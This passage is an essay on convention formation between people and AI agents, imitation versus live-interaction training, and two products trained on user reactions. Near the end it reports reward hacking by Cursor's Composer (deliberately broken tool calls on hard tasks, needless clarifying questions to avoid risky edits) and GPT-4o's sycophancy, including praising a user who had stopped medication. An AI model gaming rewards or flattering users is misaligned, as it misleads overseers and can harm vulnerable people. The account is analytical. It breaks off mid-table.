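Feedback from the matcher drives much of this shortening. Three quarters of matchers sent at least one message in the first round of twelve shapes, but only 4 percent did in the last round. About half of all matchers' messages were questions. If the matcher had picked the wrong shape, the director shortened the description less the next time. In earlier experiments, descriptions also shortened less when the experimenters restricted what the matcher could say back, so practice alone does not explain the shortening.

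The names a pair settles on do not transfer when a new matcher joins, but they tend to persist with the same partner even after the surrounding shapes change. They can also spread to new shapes. In *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025), participants described 20 tangrams alone, spent 30 rounds with a partner on ten related ones, and then described the first 20 again. Their agreements extended to shapes they had never discussed together.

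### A listener that learns after every turn

An agent in someone's home would need to pick up names like these. In *Continual Adaptation for Efficient Machine Communication*, Hawkins, Kwon and colleagues (2019) give the example of a patient who at first has to describe a medicine bottle to a visiting nurse in detail, but after a week can just ask for the "back meds". They built an agent that learns this kind of shorthand by changing its weights during the conversation.

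The agent is an image-captioning network, which gives a probability P(u | o) to any description u of an image o. After each turn it takes a few small training steps to increase

log P(u | o) + log P(o | u) − R.

The first term makes the speaker's words more likely as a description of the image they meant. The second makes that image more likely than the others on the screen, given the words. Suppose there are four pictures of cats, and the network gives "the grumpy one" a probability of 0.03 for the right cat and 0.03, 0.02 and 0.02 for the others. The agent assigns the right cat a 0.03 / 0.10, or 30 percent, probability of being the target. If training doubled all four numbers, the first term would improve, but the agent would be no better at choosing. The second term improves only if the right cat's share of the total increases.

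R penalizes forgetting. A network that trains repeatedly on a handful of sentences can lose much of what it learned before, so R measures how far the network's descriptions of unrelated images have moved from the original ones. The agent also trains on earlier turns from the same game.

Long descriptions pose another credit assignment problem. If a listener finds the right picture after hearing "two men are sitting on a bench", it is unclear which words helped. The agent extracts the noun phrases, "two men" and "a bench", and trains on them as well as on the full sentence. This prepares it for the speaker later saying only "two men".

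Hawkins and colleagues tested the agent as a listener with live human speakers, using sets of similar photographs that it could not easily tell apart at first. As it adapted, communication became more accurate and more efficient. But the game showed the agent the right picture after every turn. A household robot would not have this help, and the listener in MultiRef did not have it either.

### Adapting in context and changing the weights

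A large language model can also adapt without any change to its weights, because its input includes the conversation so far. If a user has called a spreadsheet "the monster", the model can work out what "open the monster" means from the earlier message. The adaptation is immediate, but it lasts only while the earlier message, or a note about it, remains in the input.

A change to the weights lasts longer, but it can affect everyone who uses the same copy of the model. If the model learns what one patient means by "back meds", it may misunderstand another patient who uses the phrase for different drugs. Hawkins and colleagues avoid this by starting from the original weights for each new partner, which would be expensive for a company with millions of users.

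Developers can also combine the two by changing the weights once, in advance, so that the model gets better at adapting in context. This training teaches the model how to form agreements rather than any particular agreement. Two studies from 2025 took this approach because ordinary training had not produced the ability. Hua and Artzi had earlier found that models understood a partner's increasingly short descriptions about as well as people did, but kept producing long ones themselves.

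Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, used 2,000 television scripts rather than live feedback. They found places where characters mention something at length and later refer to it more briefly. From these they made about 11,000 pairs of examples to teach the model to prefer the short later mention to a repeat of the long one. Another 10,000 pairs taught it to prefer the longer version for first mentions, so that it would not use shorthand before its partner could understand it. The model also learned to produce a marker before anything it was mentioning again.

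The test was a text-only reference game in which the speaker had to describe one of four similar household items without naming it. Another language model played the listener. Over six repetitions, Gemma, an open model from Google, shortened its descriptions by 26 percent, from 42.1 to 31.0 characters. Llama, an open model from Meta, shortened its descriptions by 14 percent. Without the extra training, models often wrote longer descriptions as the game went on and kept introducing new words.

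People in the same game shortened their descriptions to 17.3 characters. That figure leaves out the 35.5 percent of human speakers who kept changing their wording, probably because they thought they were supposed to, so it overstates how consistent people were. Hua and colleagues point out that people shorten descriptions to save effort, while their models have only learned to imitate the result.

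### Paying for every word

Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, tried to supply the missing reason. They had a speaker model and a listener model play reference games. At every turn the speaker wrote four descriptions of the target, and the listener guessed from each. Training then taught the speaker to favour the shortest description that led to a correct guess over any that were longer or had failed.

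Suppose the four descriptions were these:

| Description | Words | Did the listener find the image? |
|---|---|---|
| the red kite with a striped tail above the beach | 10 | yes |
| the red kite with the tail | 6 | yes |
| striped tail | 2 | yes |
| kite | 1 | no |

The speaker would learn to prefer "striped tail" to each of the other three. The listener also sees the earlier turns, so a short phrase from a previous description can succeed where a new one would fail. Reusing words therefore becomes the easiest way to succeed, even though this rule doesn't directly reward repetition.

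Vaduguru and colleagues then tested the speaker with live human listeners, who played 246 games with the various models. Over a game with photographs, the speaker's descriptions became 41 percent shorter and listeners' success rose by 16 percent; with tangrams, the figures were 29 and 27 percent. By the end, listeners also responded faster to this speaker than to one that had learned only from success.

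That other speaker was more accurate but much wordier, and its descriptions of photographs grew 7 percent longer during a game. A third version learned only to be brief, and a language model acting as its listener did little better than chance. The model therefore formed conventions only when training rewarded both success and brevity.

In these games, however, the model always spoke and the person always listened. The results show that people can pick up names a model proposes, but not whether the model would accept a name from a person.

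### When both sides can propose a name

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), the partners took turns as director. The 109 students played live with either another student or GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, and nobody told them which. GPT-5 also played with copies of itself. Each pair described the same ten tangrams five times, and both partners saw the right answer after every turn. GPT-5's weights stayed fixed, so it could adapt only in context.

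| Pair | Correct, first round of ten | Correct, last round | Words per description, last round | Overlap with previous description, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 | 0.43 |
| Person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | 30 | 0.30 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 | about twice that of two people |

(The overlap is the number of different words that two successive descriptions of a shape have in common, divided by the number of different words in both together.)

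Two people could agree on how to describe the shapes, and so could two copies of GPT-5, but a person and GPT-5 mostly could not. People usually compared a shape to something, such as an ice skater, while GPT-5 tended to list triangles and angles. In mixed pairs, people often proposed a short name and GPT-5 went back to describing the geometry on its next turn. When GPT-5 described shapes to a person, past success made no significant difference to its wording. In every other combination, the partner describing a shape stayed closer to the pair's last description of it if that description had worked.

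In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues tested whether GPT-5's style explained these results by instructing it to use comparisons, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. Mixed pairs now wrote descriptions about as short as those of two people, and GPT-5's partners guessed it was human 59 percent of the time. Accuracy improved somewhat, but both accuracy and overlap in wording stayed well below the levels for two people. Two copies of GPT-5 with the same instructions formed short, accurate conventions, but this comparison favours the copies because the researchers had refined the instructions by watching copies play each other.

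Jones and colleagues cite a January 2026 study by Zeng and colleagues in which mixed pairs describing pictures of baskets also failed to develop conventions. Pairs of models in that study became less accurate over time, so GPT-5's success with its own copies may depend on the model or the task.

If the agent does not adapt, people may do all the adapting. *Human Learning by Model Feedback* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2023) analysed 107,051 series of requests to Midjourney, an image generator whose weights did not change while people used it. In the longer series, users' requests grew in length, included more stock phrases such as "highly detailed", and became easier for a language model to predict. Some users were probably adding details they had forgotten, but others seem to have learned which wording worked well with Midjourney. This is a shared way of using words of a sort, though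 only the users adapted to reach it.

### The same words with a stranger

Two partners may use the same words without having agreed on them, as when two strangers both call a banana "the banana". *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of the word overlap between models depends on a pair's shared history by comparing real pairs with artificial ones. Each artificial pair combined a round from one real pair with a round from another, about the same shape and at about the same stage of the game. Both speakers had experience describing the shape, but not with each other. If pairs develop their own names, real pairs should share more words than artificial ones.

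The human data came from recordings of 42 pairs who had played live, by voice. The odds that a turn contained shared wording were nearly seven times higher in these pairs than in artificial pairs of people who had not played together. For 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents, there was no significant difference. About 98 percent of turns contained shared wording whether or not the two agents had played together.

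The agents still succeeded in 95 percent of rounds, compared with 99.8 percent for people, by describing everything in full every time. They used around 59 tokens a turn, compared with 7 for people. Late in the game, people used about 30 percent as many content words as at the start, while the agents used about 90 percent as many.

This test can't completely rule out agreements between particular agents. When turns are that long, some shared wording is almost inevitable, and the measure is already 98 percent for artificial pairs, so it could hardly be higher for real ones. The agents also had less chance to develop names. Their games stopped as soon as one of them leaked the label that identified the target, so they mentioned each shape only 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 times for people. Another measure, the amount of shared wording in each round, did differ modestly between real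 and artificial pairs of agents.

The finding also seems to conflict with Jones and colleagues' result, where copies of GPT-5 improved from 56 percent to 99, which suggests they were learning something from each other. The results may differ because Wang and colleagues chose the settings at which GPT-5 did best, including high reasoning effort, while Jones and colleagues used low effort. Agents that nearly always succeed at the first attempt have little reason to develop shared conventions.

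### Feedback, cost or a shared way of seeing

All the pairs in Jones and colleagues' experiments got the same feedback after every turn, so a lack of feedback cannot explain why mixed pairs did worst. GPT-5 may have made poor use of the feedback when it was directing a person. But with the second set of instructions, it reused wording more after a success, and mixed pairs still did worse.

The lack of a penalty for length explains more. Without one, models have no reason to shorten a description that works, and Vaduguru and colleagues got short descriptions by rewarding them. Wang and colleagues deliberately left out any such penalty to see whether agents would form agreements under the instructions people get, so their agents' wordiness is not surprising. But the missing penalty cannot be the whole explanation either, since mixed pairs that wrote short descriptions still misunderstood each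 other.

Jones and colleagues conclude that partners also need to interpret what they see in similar ways. This conclusion is plausible, but they reach it mainly by elimination, and they did not measure what GPT-5 saw in each shape. The model may have been bad at seeing tangrams. Two copies would then understand each other because they made the same mistakes, while a person would be confused. Newer models with better vision might close some of the gap without any change in how they handle conventions.

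The other studies provide some more direct evidence. Vaduguru and colleagues' model could not at first describe different tangrams distinctly, so they trained its image-processing part on descriptions people had written. The speaker they built from it then communicated with people more and more successfully. MultiRef's listener, which had also started from human examples, improved a great deal with live speakers. Neither study isolated the effect of seeing shapes as people do. A better test would train one copy of a model on people's descriptions of other tangrams, leave a second copy unchanged, and have both play with people under the same instructions.

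In Lewis's game a signal can mean anything, and wins and losses are enough to settle its meaning. If the players here lack a shared way of seeing, feedback would also have to teach that. Someone who types "ice skater" is relying on the other player to see a skater too, and ten or twenty turns of right and wrong may be too few for the other player to learn this. Feedback from many people could teach it gradually, by changing the model's weights. The model would then only need to learn from its current partner which of several sensible names to use, and it could do that in context.

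In Santoro and colleagues' terms, the speaker that Vaduguru and colleagues trained is constructive in a narrow sense, because it makes up short names that people then understand. GPT-5 often lacked a more basic trait, receptiveness to a name its partner had just used, even though Santoro and colleagues thought most AI systems were already receptive to some extent.

These studies provide almost no evidence about malleability, since none of them required a pair to change a name that was already working. An experimenter could test this by waiting until a pair had settled on "martini" and then adding a second shape that looked like a martini glass. The old name would then be ambiguous, and a malleable agent would suggest a new one or accept one from its partner. People would have to take the same test for comparison, because they also tend to keep using old names after the other shapes have changed.

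## What live interaction adds to a fixed dataset

GPT-5 had learned from an enormous amount of text and still mostly failed to settle on names with people. Practice with live partners might have helped, but so might better training examples. A fixed dataset is a set of examples that developers collect before training, and it does not change in response to what the agent does. Supporters of live interaction claim that it covers more of the situations an agent gets into, targets the agent's current mistakes, costs less and stays up to date. The evidence for these claims is uneven.

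### Drifting away from the examples

Recordings of people are good at conveying things that are hard to specify. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. But suppose an agent that has learned by copying such recordings gets stuck in a doorway. People rarely do, so the recordings contain few examples of getting out. The agent has to guess, and a bad guess takes it even further from the situations in the recordings.

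Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out the standard analysis of this problem. A task lasts T steps, and each step can cost at most 1. In the situations that the demonstrator gets into, the copied policy chooses a wrong action with probability ε. Over the whole task, the policy's extra cost can then be as high as

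T²ε.

With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the limit is 100 × 100 × 0.001 = 10. Suppose that one mistake ruins every later step. The chance of having made a mistake by step t is about 0.001 × t, which adds up to about 5 ruined steps over 100 steps. Doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples that number, which is why the limit depends on the square of T.

Their remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), has the expert label the learner's own situations:

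1. The expert demonstrates the task, and a first policy learns to copy the demonstrations.
2. The policy acts, and the expert says what they would have done in each situation it reaches.
3. A new policy learns from these labels and all the earlier examples, and the cycle repeats.

If the policy errs with probability ε in the situations that it reaches itself, the limit on its extra cost is

uTε,

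where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With u = 1 and the same numbers as before, this is 0.1, and doubling the length only doubles it. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game, where a person was the expert, and on Super Mario Bros., where a planning program was. It beat earlier methods on both.

Comparing 10 with 0.1 slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because an error rate of one in a thousand is harder to reach in the messier situations the learner gets itself into. The result also depends on mistakes being recoverable. An expert can pick up a dropped cup, so u is small. If the cup shatters, u can be as large as the rest of the task, and the limit grows with the square of T again.

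Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that copying can do much better than the old limit suggests. That limit is for a learner judged by the share of steps it gets wrong. Many modern policies, including the Playhouse agents, instead learn by minimising −Σ ln π. Over an episode, this sum is minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to everything the demonstrator did, so with enough recordings the policy's whole episodes come to resemble the demonstrator's. Foster and colleagues proved that the number of recordings needed does not have to grow with the length of the task if the total reward is capped, the same network acts at every step, and that network can represent the demonstrator's policy. Without further assumptions, interaction cannot improve on this in the worst case. In the paper's experiments, the demonstrators were trained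 programs, and longer tasks did not make the copies worse.

With human demonstrators, the last condition is doubtful, because people see and know things that an agent does not. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, tested how much this condition matters when language models are both teachers and students. When the teacher was a version of the student improved by reinforcement learning, the student could match it by copying a fixed set of its answers to maths problems, and having the teacher score the student's own attempts added nothing. When the student copied a much stronger model, it fell well short. Zhang and colleagues prove that this can happen even in a task with a single step, where there is no time to drift. The stronger teacher may rarely give answers that the student can learn, whereas scoring the student's own attempts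 can pick out the best of what it can already do.

People also make mistakes when demonstrating a task. If a demonstrator has a 5 percent chance of a mistake at each step, only about one in 170 recordings of 100 steps is free of mistakes, and about one in 28,500 recordings of 200 steps. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proved that the number of fixed recordings needed to match how such a demonstrator would perform without mistakes can grow exponentially with the task's length. If the learner can ask the same unreliable demonstrator what to do in the situations it encounters, the number grows only with the square of the length. The experiments in this paper also used models as teachers. Human demonstrators usually notice a mistake and correct it, so real recordings are probably more useful than this worst case implies.

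For robots, whose movements vary continuously, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that copying errors can grow exponentially even when the machine is stable. But it also finds that demonstrations with good coverage avoid the problem, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) likewise recommends changing how people collect demonstrations. Demonstrators could, for instance, start from awkward positions, such as wedged in a doorway. So developers can get some of the coverage in advance if they can guess where the agent will go wrong.

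On-policy data, which records what the current version of the agent did, also has a weakness. In *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026), the teacher model assigned lower and lower probability to the student's text as a task went on, which made its guidance less reliable. The proposed solution is to let the teacher take some of the turns early in training. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) found that carefully tuned training on fixed data from teacher models could match on-policy training. None of these language-model studies used human teachers, so they show when interaction can help in principle, but not how much a person's reactions help.

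### Feedback against more demonstrations

CerealBar provides the most direct comparison of live feedback and recorded games with human players. A recorded game shows what a good player does, including much that the follower can already do, whereas live feedback is about something the follower has just done. In their second experiment, Suhr and Artzi trained one version of the follower on live leaders' approval and disapproval. They trained another by adding an equivalent number of recorded games between two people after each round. Leaders played live with both versions, and workers later judged the versions' accuracy.

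The two versions improved about equally, and the one that learned from feedback used less than half as many demonstrations. The comparison lasted only three rounds because there were not enough recorded games to continue it. Matching the other version is still a good result for feedback, because a recorded game gives the right action at every step, while disapproval of a left turn doesn't tell the agent what it should have done instead. Feedback probably made up for this because it was given on mistakes the agent actually made.

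However, people criticise only the mistakes they mind. In the longer experiment, six of the seven kinds of error that workers looked for became less common over the 11 rounds. The exception was inefficient routes, perhaps because few leaders criticised a follower that eventually reached its destination.

The tie also does not hold for a weak agent. The agent that rose from 34.8 to 64.2 percent in five rounds had started with only 144 recorded games, while the others had 456 and began at 70.6 percent. The 312 additional recordings therefore made a difference of 36 points, while about 800 games with live feedback, more than twice as many, added 29. An agent that gets most things wrong receives mainly negative feedback, which is much less useful to it than demonstrations. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) similarly notes that, for language models, on-policy data is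 not always best and its value depends on the stage of training.

A CerealBar game cost $2.91 on average, and a game with the agent needs one paid player instead of the two needed for a demonstration. But the team also paid workers to judge the results, and each new version of the agent consisted of ten networks that took about 29 hours each to train. Users of a real product would give feedback for free, as long as they kept using it. The weak agent's first partners liked almost none of their games with it and stayed because Suhr and Artzi were paying them. Most unpaid users would have left. Cheap feedback is therefore available mainly to an agent that is already fairly good, and developers usually use fixed data to make it that good.

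### Keeping up with the people

Little evidence supports the intuitive claim that live interaction helps by giving an agent fresher data. Word meanings change over time and differ between groups, so recordings from last year or from another town could teach an agent the wrong meaning of "near". But researchers can also capture changes that spread slowly through a large group by collecting a new fixed dataset every year. For those changes, live interaction is only faster.

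CerealBar shows that what people ask for can change during a single experiment. The share of instructions that named exactly one card rose from 81.5 to 88.7 percent, and leaders left more of the walking to the follower. Recordings from the first round would have matched the later requests less well. These changes were in what leaders wanted done, and it is unclear whether the meaning of their words also changed. Their instructions stayed at about 8.6 tokens, whereas descriptions in reference games get shorter. All the workers came from places where most people speak English, and the study did not test the agent with an entirely new group. It therefore cannot show whether an agent that has learned one group's conventions would misunderstand another's.

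Progress is also harder to measure with fresh data. CerealBar's first agent scored higher when Suhr and Artzi redeployed it, although only its users had changed. To get a repeatable measure, they tested each round's agent on the same set of recorded instructions from games between people. The score, which rewards collecting the right cards and stopping near where the human player stopped, rose from 39.7 to a peak of 46.4. User adaptation cannot explain this gain on fixed instructions.

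Developers can also inspect a fixed dataset and remove errors and private details before an agent learns from it. They have less time to do this when an agent learns during use, and Suhr and Artzi warn that such systems need monitoring because they may pick up behaviour that harms users. Their workers knew that their instructions and feedback would train the agent, and their identities are hidden in the released data. Someone correcting a robot at home may forget that it is learning, and may mention medicines, visitors or when the house is empty. Early users are also exposed to the agent's mistakes. A bad follower in CerealBar loses its partner a few points, but a robot that brings the wrong "back meds" could do serious harm.

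Developers can use both live interaction and fixed datasets, as Santoro and colleagues recommend. CerealBar's live feedback became a fixed dataset as soon as each round ended.

### Could text and automatic rewards be enough?

The strongest objection to live training is that language models acquired much of their symbolic competence without it, by predicting existing text. As early as 2021, Santoro and colleagues reported that such a model could correctly use and conjugate an invented verb after reading a definition. They also wrote a test of finding what seemingly unrelated things have in common, such as particle physics, tennis rackets and sewing, which all involve strings. Models had some success on it.

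In mathematics and programming, developers can add rewards that a computer calculates automatically. For example, a computer can check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean, so developers can reward proofs that pass without anyone having to read them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that the methods behind recent proofs should extend to "anything you can definitely test".

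Santoro and colleagues proposed a test that suits this objection well. They wrote that a model would give stronger evidence of constructive behaviour if, for example, it constructed a new mathematical concept in order to prove something new. In 2026, AI proved many new results, including some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, but it is less clear whether it needed new concepts to do so.

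The 377 results that OpenAI announced on October 6 included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof introduced no new concepts, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Alexander Dunn, one of the mathematicians whose techniques it used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". It therefore meets only half of the test. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that most of the results came from a single prompt, so people can have given the model little or no feedback while it was working on them.

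An earlier result comes closer. In August, a research version of Anthropic's model Claude made progress on another question about the primes. The mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide". A new proof idea may still use old concepts in a new way, but Maynard's expert judgement is that the model did more than recombine them.

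The proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself is the hardest to classify. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on November 20 as 17 million lines of Lean, after months of work with Claude. Borretti (2026), in *Re*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge set the task of combining two ideas from a simplified setting, one of them "already new and shocking", and guided the work to the right comparable case. From there, he says, Claude "far outpaced me". One of those ideas may be the new concept that the test requires, but the account does not make clear who came up with it. Quanta Magazine reports in *Transformation* that experts in the field cannot make sense of the written outline, so a verdict must wait until someone understands the proof.

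Alpöge's guidance was very rich live feedback from an expert who had been preparing for this problem since student days. The contrast with OpenAI's single prompts suggests that such guidance still helps with the hardest problems, though both the problems and the models differed. A finished proof also cannot show how much human judgements in these models' earlier training contributed to the results.

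People contributed to the automatic check as well. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof within a day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026), partly because Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. They only had to confirm that Alpöge's code proved that exact statement. A program could check the proof because mathematicians had already agreed on what the words meant. Nobody has settled the meaning of "near me" in this way, and it can't be settled permanently if the people at the table set the standard.

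Lean also checks only whether a proof is valid, not whether anyone can follow it. Santoro and colleagues stress that a major goal of proofs is to convey understanding, and the AI proofs of 2026 are weakest at this. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on the Riemann hypothesis: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Mohammed Abouzaid told Quanta Magazine that an earlier paper written with Claude, on a famous question about the six-dimensional sphere, was "so poorly written that it will take a while to check". Torres also describes a study of OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. The theorem stands, but the study found that the written proof published to explain it to people uses a different argument from the Lean proof.

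A Lean library of 17 million lines almost certainly defines many new terms. Until mathematicians start using them, these terms are useful only inside one system, like the robot's private label CUP-7, and are not yet symbols because nobody has agreed on them.

### Which traits need a live partner

Fixed text seems to be enough for most of what Santoro and colleagues call receptive and embedded behaviour, at least for conventions that many people have already written down. Automatic rewards can take a model some way towards constructive behaviour, because they can show that a new idea works, though not that other people will adopt it. Even learning what people will adopt may not require live people during training, since Vaduguru and colleagues' speaker learned to make up short names with another model as its listener, and people later understood them.

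Meaningful behaviour, including explaining one's reasoning, seems to need human judges. But the judges can read explanations afterwards, just as the Playhouse annotators watched recordings, and their judgements can go into a fixed dataset.

The strongest argument for live partners comes from malleability and the part of receptiveness that concerns one particular person. No dataset can contain the name that two partners will settle on tomorrow, and an agent trying to change what a word means has to find out whether the other person goes along with it. Recordings and simulated partners can probably teach an agent how to handle such exchanges in general, but it has to interact with a particular person to learn what that person now means by "near", whether it stores what it learns in its weights or only in its memory of the conversation.

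## Two products trained on their users' reactions

Two companies have described in some detail how they trained a product on its users' reactions. Cursor trained the AI models in its code editor this way, and they improved by the company's own measures. OpenAI added users' ratings to ChatGPT's training in April 2025 and withdrew the new version within days because it flattered people. Most of the evidence is limited to what the companies chose to publish.

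### When to show nothing

Cursor Tab is a completion model. Whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, it predicts what they will do next and can show the prediction as a suggestion. The programmer presses Tab to accept the suggestion or ignores it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles over 400 million requests a day. The feedback is live and implicit, since programmers press Tab to get the code, not to grade the model.

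Unwanted suggestions are distracting, and sometimes even a perfect model could not know what the programmer is about to do. The model therefore has to learn when to show nothing. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, apparently used a separate filter that hid any suggestion scoring below 15 percent. Cursor put the decision into the reward instead. In a simplified version, the model receives

- 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion,
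- −0.25 if the user rejects it, and
- 0 if it shows nothing.

If the user would accept with probability p, showing the suggestion earns an average of

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

A suggestion with a 60 percent chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.35, and one with a 10 percent chance has an expected reward of −0.15. Showing nothing earns 0, so a suggestion is worth showing only if its chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. For any other threshold t, the reward would be 1 − t for a suggestion that is accepted and −t for one that isn't.

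Nobody has to tell the model which situations call for silence. Suppose it makes a suggestion ten times in similar situations and users accept once. The rewards add up to 0.75 − 9 × 0.25 = −1.5, so training makes suggestions less likely in those situations and silence more likely. Cursor's engineers chose the threshold, but the users determine which suggestions clear it. (The real reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion.)

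The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, because 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. For example, suppose users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model and rejected 70. With the new model, they would see 79, accept about 30 and reject about 49. So the new model seems to have cut mainly the suggestions that users did not want.

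One drawback is that users cannot react to suggestions they never see, so a model that has almost stopped making a certain kind of suggestion will get little evidence that users have started to want it. The training step also requires on-policy data, so Cursor has to release each new version before it can collect the data for the next. Releasing a version and collecting the data took one and a half to two hours per cycle.

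### A new version every five hours

Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands at a programmer's request. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described the cycle in March 2026:

1. Users work with the current version, and Cursor's software records how they respond.
2. Cursor converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
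3. It uses the rewards to adjust all the model's weights.
4. It tests the new version, partly on CursorBench, a set of tasks taken from its own engineers' work.
5. If nothing has become significantly worse, the new version replaces the old one.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. CerealBar's rounds worked in much the same way, but its players were paid to play and give feedback, while Composer's users are doing their own work.

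Cursor wanted feedback from real users because computers are much easier to simulate than people. Even so, Composer learned most of its skill in simulation, and live feedback mainly adjusts a model that can already program. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further training on code, followed by reinforcement learning on a large set of coding tasks in simulated Cursor sessions.

Jackson and colleagues do not publish the full reward. *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes two measures that Cursor uses to judge changes to the software around its models. These give an idea of what Cursor can observe. The first, "Keep Rate", is the share of the agent's code that is still in the user's project after a fixed time. The second uses a language model to judge from the user's next message whether they are satisfied. A user who pastes in an error report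 is probably unhappy, while one who moves on to the next feature is probably satisfied. Moving on is less ambiguous here than in WildChat, because Cursor can also check whether the user kept the code.

Cursor measured the effect of live training on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users and compare the results. The agent's edits stayed in the project 2.28 percent more often, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3 percent. The gains were modest, and Cursor did not publish the starting values or the margins of error. The training probably rewarded something close to the first two measures, so they are weaker evidence that the code itself got better, and people also keep code with bugs they have not noticed.

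An agent can still learn conventions from which of its edits people keep and which they rewrite. Every programming team has its own conventions, such as how to name variables or where to put tests, and a programmer who renames all the agent's variables shows that it got the naming wrong. But if Cursor pools the reactions of all its users, the model learns what programmers accept in general. In March 2026 the company was exploring versions for particular organisations, which could learn each one's habits.

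SpaceX has since bought the company, as Cursor (2026) announced in August. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the editor is now called Grok Build.

### Broken calls and needless questions

Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. One involved tool calls, the fixed-format requests it writes to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded every example with an invalid call, so those attempts could never count against Composer. Composer then learned to write invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

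Cursor does not explain the mechanism, but the arithmetic of Tab's rewards suggests one. Discarding an example has roughly the same effect as giving it a reward of 0. Suppose a success gets a reward of 1, a failure gets −1, and the model fails on a certain kind of task four times out of five. A genuine attempt then gets an average reward of −0.6. Because that is below 0, training makes genuine attempts less likely and everything else, including broken calls, more likely. On easy tasks, genuine attempts average more than 0, so broken calls disappear. Cursor solved the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples.

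The other shortcut was harder to fix. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not lose anything for code it had not written. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Some of these questions are useful, as when the Playhouse agent asked which ball the setter meant, so Cursor could not penalise them all. A reward of 0 for doing nothing had produced a sensible balance in Tab, but a quirk of Composer's reward function meant that the incentive to ask never went away, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall while monitoring the model and changed the reward until the share stabilised, but it has not published the new formula.

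Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating riskier but also easier to catch, because real users trying to get something done are harder to satisfy than a benchmark. This argument is only partly convincing, since Cursor credits its own monitoring, not complaints, with catching the needless questions, and a user who gets a polite question may not realise that anything is wrong. It helped that Cursor was tracking the share of responses with edits, which showed the problem clearly.

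Simulated training produces odd habits too. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes a model that started leaving long trains of thought in code comments, and Cursor added further rewards to correct such behaviour. Cursor also built tests of when an agent should ask for clarification and when it should trust a user who has already confirmed a decision, according to AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), which covers a talk by Cursor's Lee Robinson.

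Both of Composer's shortcuts exploited how Cursor recorded and scored the model's behaviour. Neither required the user to believe anything false, an important difference from what happened at OpenAI.

### How a thumbs-up outweighed a better judgement

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025. Users quickly noticed sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes one of the more serious cases, in which a user wrote that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls,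 and ChatGPT said it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI trains its models on several weighted rewards at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI thinks this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

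A reward can lose influence in this way even if nobody changes it. Let P be the primary score of an answer, T the score based on thumbs, and w the weight on thumbs, so that the total reward is

R = (1 − w)P + wT.

Suppose that someone asks about a bad business plan. With made-up scores, an honest answer and a flattering one could compare as follows:

| Answer | P | T | R if w = 0 | R if w = 0.2 | R if w = 0.4 |
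|---|---|---|---|---|---|
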